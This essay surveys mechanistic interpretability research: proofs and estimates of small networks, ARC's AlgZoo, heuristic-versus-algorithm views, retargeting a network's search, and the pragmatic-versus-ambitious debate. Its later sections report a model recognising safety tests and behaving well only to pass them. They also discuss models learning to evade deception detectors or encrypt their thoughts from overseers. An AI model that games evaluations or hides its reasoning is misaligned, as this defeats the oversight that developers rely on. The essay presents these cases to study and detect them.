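Many of the networks without a guarantee did not fit the explanation. In some, neurons that should have shared a single direction did not, and in others some pairs of corners were missing. Excluding these networks left 55, with an average guarantee of 91.7%. All 100 networks had the single-neuron properties that the two earlier accounts described, so those properties had not revealed the difference, which the researchers found through the failed proofs.

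The zero for the elimination account is weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues wrote that proof themselves and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. Stander and colleagues had also tested their account with causal interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not work by elimination, they got results in the same direction. In this dispute, a successful proof was therefore better evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention, but a failed proof was only weak evidence against one.

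### Estimates instead of proofs

An estimate, unlike a proof, doesn't have to assume the worst about errors. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, is looking for explanations that estimate what a network does without proving it. In the example with 100 errors, an estimator would treat the signs as unrelated unless there was a reason to think otherwise, and expect a total of about 10. The center used to call this kind of reasoning a "heuristic argument" and now prefers "mechanistic estimate". "Heuristic" here describes the researcher's reasoning, not rules of thumb inside the network.

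An estimate is mechanistic if it follows from the network's structure rather than from trying examples. Trying random examples is hard to beat, since a few thousand of them give a good estimate of accuracy. The center conjectures that, for any amount of computing, some mechanistic method can do at least as well on average as trying random examples.

Its stricter measure, called surprise accounting, counts bits. Each check of the weights that an explanation requires adds bits according to how unlikely its result was. A check with two equally likely results adds one bit. Any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy also adds bits. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits that training used to select the network. That number can't exceed the length of the weights, so an explanation that is complete by this standard can't be longer than the network.

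The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that other researchers can try to explain. The center has spent the most time on the networks that read a list one number at a time and output the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest of these networks that it describes has ten weights. It reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it has to pick the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 pairs. The difference between its two output scores is always *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive but take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, knowing which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. In the other two, the answer is reliable only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ are almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The error rate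 calculated from this is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000.

They needed 14 bits to check the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them, 4 bits for the first four regions, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training needed, so they consider the explanation complete. The ten weights would take 320 bits at 32 bits each.

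A network with 32 weights takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking regions one at a time scales poorly to larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to group similar cases. Their estimate roughly matched random sampling, and they think they more or less understand the network.

The center's researchers have not matched random sampling at estimating the accuracy of a 432-weight network that finds the second largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The center says that doing so would be a major research breakthrough. Five of the network's 16 neurons track maxima, such as the largest number so far with one position left out. These values help because leaving out the largest number gives the second largest. For the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives 9,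 5 and 9. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but it has 22 neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and the researchers couldn't match most of its neurons to those in their own design.

Any programmer can write a short procedure for finding the second-largest number, so the problem itself has a Type 1 theory. The hard part is explaining how this particular network does it. The center's standard is also demanding, because an explanation must account for how often the network fails. The partial explanation might still be enough for someone who only wanted to change what those five neurons do.

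In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its plan to explain networks and use the explanations to detect and address misalignment "an ambitious bet". ARC wants an algorithm that produces these explanations, which people may not be able to read. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

### Is there always something simple to find?

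Ayonrinde and Jaburi do want explanations that people can understand. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can answer new questions only if it has learned regularities from its training data, and regularities are what make data compressible. The data come from a world that follows natural laws, so they conclude that a network that generalises must contain some of the same structure. They accept that networks may also memorise answers or use "bags of faulty heuristics", but they cite networks such as the one Nanda and colleagues studied as evidence that some learn genuine algorithms.

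This is a good argument that a network which generalises has some structure, but not that the structure is simple enough for a person to understand. The forces in a protein follow physical laws, yet if Marr was right, no simplified theory predicts its shape. Othello-GPT is a closer example because it apparently relies on hundreds of narrow rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's exception for faulty heuristics doesn't obviously cover rules that work. If a collection of working rules counts as a generalising algorithm, the conjecture implies that people can understand all of it. If it doesn't, the conjecture may be true and still leave out much of what networks do.

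Seiller's result does not settle the question, because it concerns typical programs and training does not choose weights at random. The successes with modular addition do not settle it either, because researchers chose that task partly for its compact theory. Failing to explain the 432-weight network would not refute the conjecture, for the reason Marr gave.

An explanation could also be much shorter than a network and still too long for anyone to read. Marr thought that the way people separate an object from its background might involve many kinds of knowledge, which researchers would have to work out one by one. A language model may also rely on many kinds of knowledge. The eight billion weights of Llama 3 8B take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. An explanation a thousand times shorter would still fill about 27 books of 100,000 words.

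## What should interpretability try to explain?

A full explanation of every new model would be too long for anyone to read, so researchers have to choose which parts of a network to explain. Their choices differ because they disagree about the purpose of an explanation and about whether lookup, heuristics or algorithms account for most of a network's behaviour. The disagreement is clear when they consider whether anyone can rule out harmful behaviour on untested inputs before a developer releases a model.

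Ordinary testing can't rule out rare misbehavior. Suppose a developer tests a model on a million prompts drawn at random from those users send, and every answer is harmless. A model that misbehaves on three prompts in a million would still pass this test about 5% of the time, so the developer can't confidently exclude that rate. Over a billion user prompts, such a model would misbehave about 3,000 times. If the model also passed a larger test, the developer could rule out lower rates, but only for prompts like those in the test.

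### Three faulty machines

The adding machines show why the answer depends on the kind of computation. Suppose that a saboteur has tampered with three of them.

In the table machine, the saboteur has changed one entry, so it prints 84 for 48 + 26.

In the rule machine, each original rule gives one point to the answers it favours. The right answer always gets three points from these rules, and a wrong one gets at most two. The saboteur has added two rules. One gives 84 another 0.75 points whenever the first number is 48, and the other does the same whenever the second number is 26. On 48 + 26, the answer 84 gets two points from the last-digit and parity rules and 1.5 from the new rules, so it beats 74, which gets three. On every other problem, at most one of the new rules applies, so a wrong 84 gets at most 2.75 points and loses to the right answer.

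The search machine proposes answers and keeps the first one that passes a check. It should check that subtracting the second number from the answer gives the first. The saboteur's version instead checks whether the person marking the sums will accept the answer. It gets every sum right if the marker is careful, but if the marker's answer sheet contains a misprint, it prints the misprint.

| Machine | Wrong answers with a careful marker | What an inspector has to check |
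|---|---|---|
| Table | one | all 10,000 entries |
| Rule | one | every set of rules that can apply to the same problem |
| Search | none | the condition for accepting an answer |

A correct entry in the table gives no information about the next one, so the inspector has to read them all. Reading the rule machine's rules one at a time would turn up two odd rules, neither of which causes errors on its own. The search machine passes any number of tests, but one line of its program explains what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Without knowing where a misprint is, the inspector can predict that the machine will copy it.

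A real network mixes lookup, heuristics and algorithms, and its parts have no labels. Anyone inspecting the network would have to find the parts and then show that they had found them all.

### Understanding the whole network

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Researchers who could make such predictions could answer the question about untested inputs. The programme rests on a common hypothesis in deep learning, that networks generalise because they use the same computation for many inputs, so it suits networks that rely mainly on compact, reusable mechanisms.

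Sharkey and colleagues contrast reverse engineering with a method that starts from a concept, such as deception, and looks for the parts of the network that represent it. Starting from a concept is easier, but it finds only what researchers think to look for, and they wouldn't think to look for a rule about 48 and 84. Anyone who wants to rule out unforeseen behaviour therefore has a reason to prefer reverse engineering.

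Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the full programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a debugger, which lets a programmer look inside a running program. Programmers without one insert commands that print a few values at a time, and they learn very little from each experiment. Similarly, it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Gao also argues that a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, and that future systems will probably look very different from current ones.

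Gao thinks progress is measurable. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also uses a harder test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, not just over prompts for the task. But the team got these results by training new, more interpretable models from scratch. Even in those models, neurons picked at random are much harder to understand than the ones in the published circuits. Gao also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise. He hopes for a fully interpretable counterpart of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018.

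A commenter on Gao's essay replied that full understanding is out of reach because models inherit much of the detail of the world. Limiting the goal to one question at a time doesn't help, because being certain of an answer requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model overturns it. Explaining how the rule machine gets 48 + 27 right, for example, doesn't show that the saboteur's rules are absent. The commenter once hoped that good estimates would be enough, but became less optimistic because the remaining parts of a model can compensate when researchers remove others, and because some attention heads work against the answer that the rest of the model supports.

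This is a strong objection to any promise of certainty, but a weaker one to the research itself, since Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible and still expects the attempt to be useful. Another commenter, a mathematician, suggested that researchers might find good explanations for many small regions of the data, which together cover everything relevant, but no explanation that holds for all of it. One would expect this from a bag of heuristics. This possibility would matter more for assurance than the first objection, because any assurance would then depend on showing that the regions cover every input the model will receive.

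### Collecting the rules

Some researchers think interpretability should use heuristics as its unit of explanation. The strongest version, which dates from 2024, holds that a network contains only heuristics. In increasing order of ambition, its supporters could explain a single answer as the combined effect of a set of heuristics, list all the heuristics that serve one task, or list every heuristic in the model. They accept that several lists may explain the same answer equally well, so the 45,543 labelled circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted in one small network would not trouble them.

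The best argument for the view is that researchers looking for the algorithms networks use for arithmetic and Othello found large numbers of narrow rules that people could read. The main objection is that the view fits any network. A computer consists of logic gates that are each easy to understand, but nobody can explain a web browser by describing the gates. The view is testable only if it includes limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others.

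A study of ciphers shows how hard it can be to tell heuristics from a general procedure. Researchers asked GPT-4 to decode text in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model was unusually good at shifts of 13, by far the most common online, which suggests it had stored them as a special case. It also did better when the shift was short and when the decoded text was a likely phrase. The researchers interpreted the better results on short shifts as a sign of noisy step-by-step reasoning, since fewer steps leave less room for error. But a model could get the same results by using rules such as "b becomes a" if it could chain them only a few times.

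On a related view from early 2026, a language model is an enormous lookup table whose entries are short circuits, each too shallow to plan anything. This would explain why today's models can be very capable without relentlessly pursuing goals. Developers might then make a model safe by finding its bad circuits and weakening or deleting them. One guess, which its author calls extremely speculative, is that a model with a trillion weights has fewer than 10¹⁵ circuits, few enough that thorough safety training could check nearly all of them.

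Critics pointed out that shallow circuits can combine into almost any program, especially when a model writes out its steps. It is also unclear what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact to be safe. The rule machine supports the first point, because its two extra rules cause errors only when they act together. Checking every pair among 10¹⁵ circuits would take about 5 × 10²⁹ checks.

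Assurance about a bag of heuristics would therefore need a limit on the combined effect of its rules. Where the rules' effects add up, an inspector can calculate this limit. In the rule machine, the right answer always leads by at least one point, and the new rules can add up to one and a half points to 84, so the inspector knows there may be a fault before trying any sums. In a network with thousands of rules, the same calculation would flag possible faults everywhere, because it assumes that all the rules act together in the worst possible way. Worst-case assumptions weakened the compact proofs in the same way.

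### Finding the goal

If a network searches, an inspector might be able to learn most of what matters from its goal. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the safety researcher John Wentworth proposes changing the goal directly to achieve alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Researchers would find the network's internal concept for what they want, such as "what the user intends", find its search process, and make that concept the goal of the search. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

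The plan assumes that the network has a usable concept for the target. Wentworth expects this because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of learner arrive at the same concepts. The plan also assumes that the network has a general-purpose search process of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues worried about. Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defines this as a process that accepts any goal from a wide class and plans how to reach it. The process need not gather information or carry out its plans itself.

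The plan is attractive because developers would set the network's internal goal themselves, so they would no longer have to worry that training had produced the wrong one. They would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't think the plan is robust enough for a system far more intelligent than people.

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the systems people worry about will contain such a process. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then its behaviour would depend mostly on how it came up with those plans, which changing the goal would not affect. If it came up with only harmful plans, a network with a good goal could only choose the least harmful one.

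Wentworth replied that many shortcuts don't depend on the goal. A program solving a maze, for example, can estimate its distance to the exit by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line, wherever the exit is. People also seem to have a search process that accepts new goals. He listed the tasks that one colleague had taken on in a couple of years, from prototyping an office to finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

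Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish combines search with highly specialised knowledge about which positions lead to a win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endings and its judgment of positions would be useless, and it would have to learn replacements for both. On this view, a retargeted system would pursue the new goal much less competently than the old one, and other systems might outcompete it. Both sides may be right about different systems. Straight-line distance in a maze still helps when the goal changes because it describes the maze, but Stockfish's knowledge is specific to winning.

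Researchers could change the plans of a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing game, but they could not read a goal from it, so there may be no single place to write a new one. In that case, "Just Retarget the Search" would not work. Wentworth accepts this and suggests that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. This is the weakest part of his case, because a model can do harm with many narrow skills, and a model that writes out its reasoning can search by guessing and checking even if no single pass contains a search.

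If a network does have a separate goal, finding it would be the most efficient way to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. Researchers would also have to show that nothing else determines its behavior. The chess network Leela sometimes looks ahead correctly but plays a different move because of a learned preference, so researchers who knew its goal could not always predict its moves.

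### Explaining motives

People predict one another's behaviour from beliefs and goals, without knowing anything about neurons. An explanation of a model could work at the same level. It wouldn't matter whether a lookup table, a set of heuristics or a search produced the behaviour, as long as the behaviour is regular enough to summarise.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations should cover several levels at once. It borrows three levels from a later version of Marr's theory. For a cash register, the computational level is what it does, which is add. The algorithmic level is how it adds, working through decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level is the hardware it uses, such as gears or chips. The table machine and the column machine are the same at the computational level but differ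 below it.

He et al. apply the levels to deception. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for a model, what purpose the lying serves, and which inputs and internal states determine whether it lies. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the implementation level, they would ask which parts of the model carry this out. He et al. say that most research has been on the implementation level, with some on the algorithmic level and little on the computational one. Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

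The levels also constrain each other. Othello-GPT's eight layers, for example, rule out an algorithm that updates the board one move at a time.

In a small 2026 experiment, researchers tried to predict agents' behaviour from their motives. They trained the agents to find one kind of object in a maze and then another, such as black plus signs followed by red circles, using 24 combinations of colour and shape. During training, the agents saw only one object at a time. The researchers then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one each agent chose. The choices followed a pattern. For example, agents trained to find red diamonds often went for other red objects.

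The researchers summarised each agent by giving every combination a value score, *v*. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is then

e^*v*(A) / ( e^*v*(A) + e^*v*(B) )

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one higher. The 24 scores replace 276 probabilities, one for each possible pair. The researchers also predicted the scores from the training sequence alone, including for sequences they had not used to develop the method.

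This is a successful prediction about untested inputs. But it concerns average tendencies, and 24 scores can't describe an agent that behaves differently in one particular maze. A description at this level would also miss a tampered table entry. Different motives can produce the same choices, as with the search machine that seeks the marker's approval. The researchers haven't yet shown that the method works on language models, whose behaviour can depend on small details of the prompt.

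### Judging by results

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team that had looked for stored facts in Pythia announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that it now works directly on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence. The team judges its methods by proxy tasks, which can be measured on today's models and stand in for the real problem. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought.

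The position doesn't depend on which kind of computation dominates, though the team's reasons for changing course fit a messy mixture better than tidy algorithms. The team was disappointed by progress on reverse engineering, including its own, and found that existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These became steadily better at reconstructing activations, but the team couldn't tell how useful a smaller reconstruction error was. It learned more by trying them on tasks. They were good at revealing unexpected things, but the team's prediction that classifiers built on their features would generalise better to new kinds of data mostly proved false.

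The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing tests for misaligned behaviour, the model misbehaved 0% of the time, because it had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented being in a test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better.

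Claude was behaving somewhat like the search machine with a careful marker, and the researchers exposed the problem without knowing how the model recognised tests or decided what to do. This is the best argument for the pragmatic view. The 8% is less certain than the change from zero suggests, because subtracting a direction can have side effects, and Google DeepMind calls ruling these out a core difficulty. The method also makes existing tests more informative, but it doesn't extend them to inputs that nobody has tried.

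Neel Nanda, who leads the team and was the first author of the modular addition study, acknowledges this limit. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he hoped that researchers could detect 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and use other techniques to fill the gaps. At that rate, up to 19% of the concepts would go undetected. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as seeing no "realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

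Several critics think that the change of course gives up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their discoveries would be good for, least of all within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from small, practical steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability takes extra work, but on a proxy task it competes with methods that never look inside the model. The research that survives is then whatever scored well, which may not be what produced understanding. This objection has some force, because a correct explanation can be useful later without improving the current score. But proxy tasks can also measure understanding. In one, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers had to identify it.

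*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, lists cases where interpretability helped people build better systems, which a different kind of sceptic says has never happened. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining an image classifier's decisions to build a better classifier. More recently, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led to improvements in other network designs.

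### How hard can a network be to read?

Some people doubt that researchers should expect to find readable algorithms in neural networks. According to one argument from 2024, a trained network is a circuit in the computer scientist's sense, a large collection of simple operations wired together. Gradient descent is a single, simple method, but the circuits it produces could each be complicated in a different way.

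Computer scientists have tried for decades to prove that particular problems need large circuits. But nobody has proved that any problem whose solutions are easy to check needs a circuit that grows faster than linearly with the size of the input. Either people are bad at reasoning about circuits, or there are many clever small circuits that nobody has thought of, and either would make interpretability harder.

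The question about untested inputs is closely related to the well-known problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. If 1 stands for a harmful action, this is the question a safety inspector wants to answer. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, trying every case takes about 10³⁰ runs. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every circuit, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

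By this argument, no single method can be expected to clear every possible network, but developers only need to clear the ones they build. Engineers routinely prove facts about large computer chips because people designed the chips from regular parts. The modular addition network also turned out to have regular parts, and researchers could describe it in a page. The disagreement is therefore about whether training produces regular parts in large models. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks show that identical outputs don't guarantee regular parts.

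Even this sceptic thinks studying particular networks is worthwhile, for a different purpose. A network that does something nobody can program may contain a method of inference worth learning. Researchers could extract that method and use it to build a system by hand that people understand from the start.

### Reading a network while it learns

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 ICML *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, at a machine learning conference, around the debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The previous workshop, in 2025, attracted more than 600 people.

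Work published in 2026 falls on both sides. Anthropic's J-lens reads concepts from a model without a full account of the model's mechanisms, while the Alignment Research Center still wants complete explanations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that some tools serve neither aim. It gives the example of a tool that translates activations into sentences, and argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a sentence and that the sentences can describe thoughts the model didn't have.

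Researchers can also use interpretability to shape a network while it learns. *Intentional Design*, by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes guiding training by understanding what the model is learning. Goodfire says it doesn't want to write rules into networks by hand. If guiding training this way worked, developers could weaken a bad rule or goal as it formed, and might favor solutions with regular parts that are easier to check.

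If developers penalise a network each time a tool detects deception, the network may learn not to deceive, or it may learn to deceive in ways the tool can't detect, because training rewards whatever passes the check. Commenters on Gao's essay disagreed about how serious this risk is. One thought that researchers can slow the process by using the tool to choose between training methods instead of training directly against it. Another warned that a capable system could in effect encrypt its thoughts so that overseers couldn't read them. Gao's supporters see this as a reason to understand mechanisms fully, because a tool that reads only a few signals is easier to evade. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping one tool out of training and using it only for the final inspection, but each time they retrain a model that fails, that inspection becomes part of training too.
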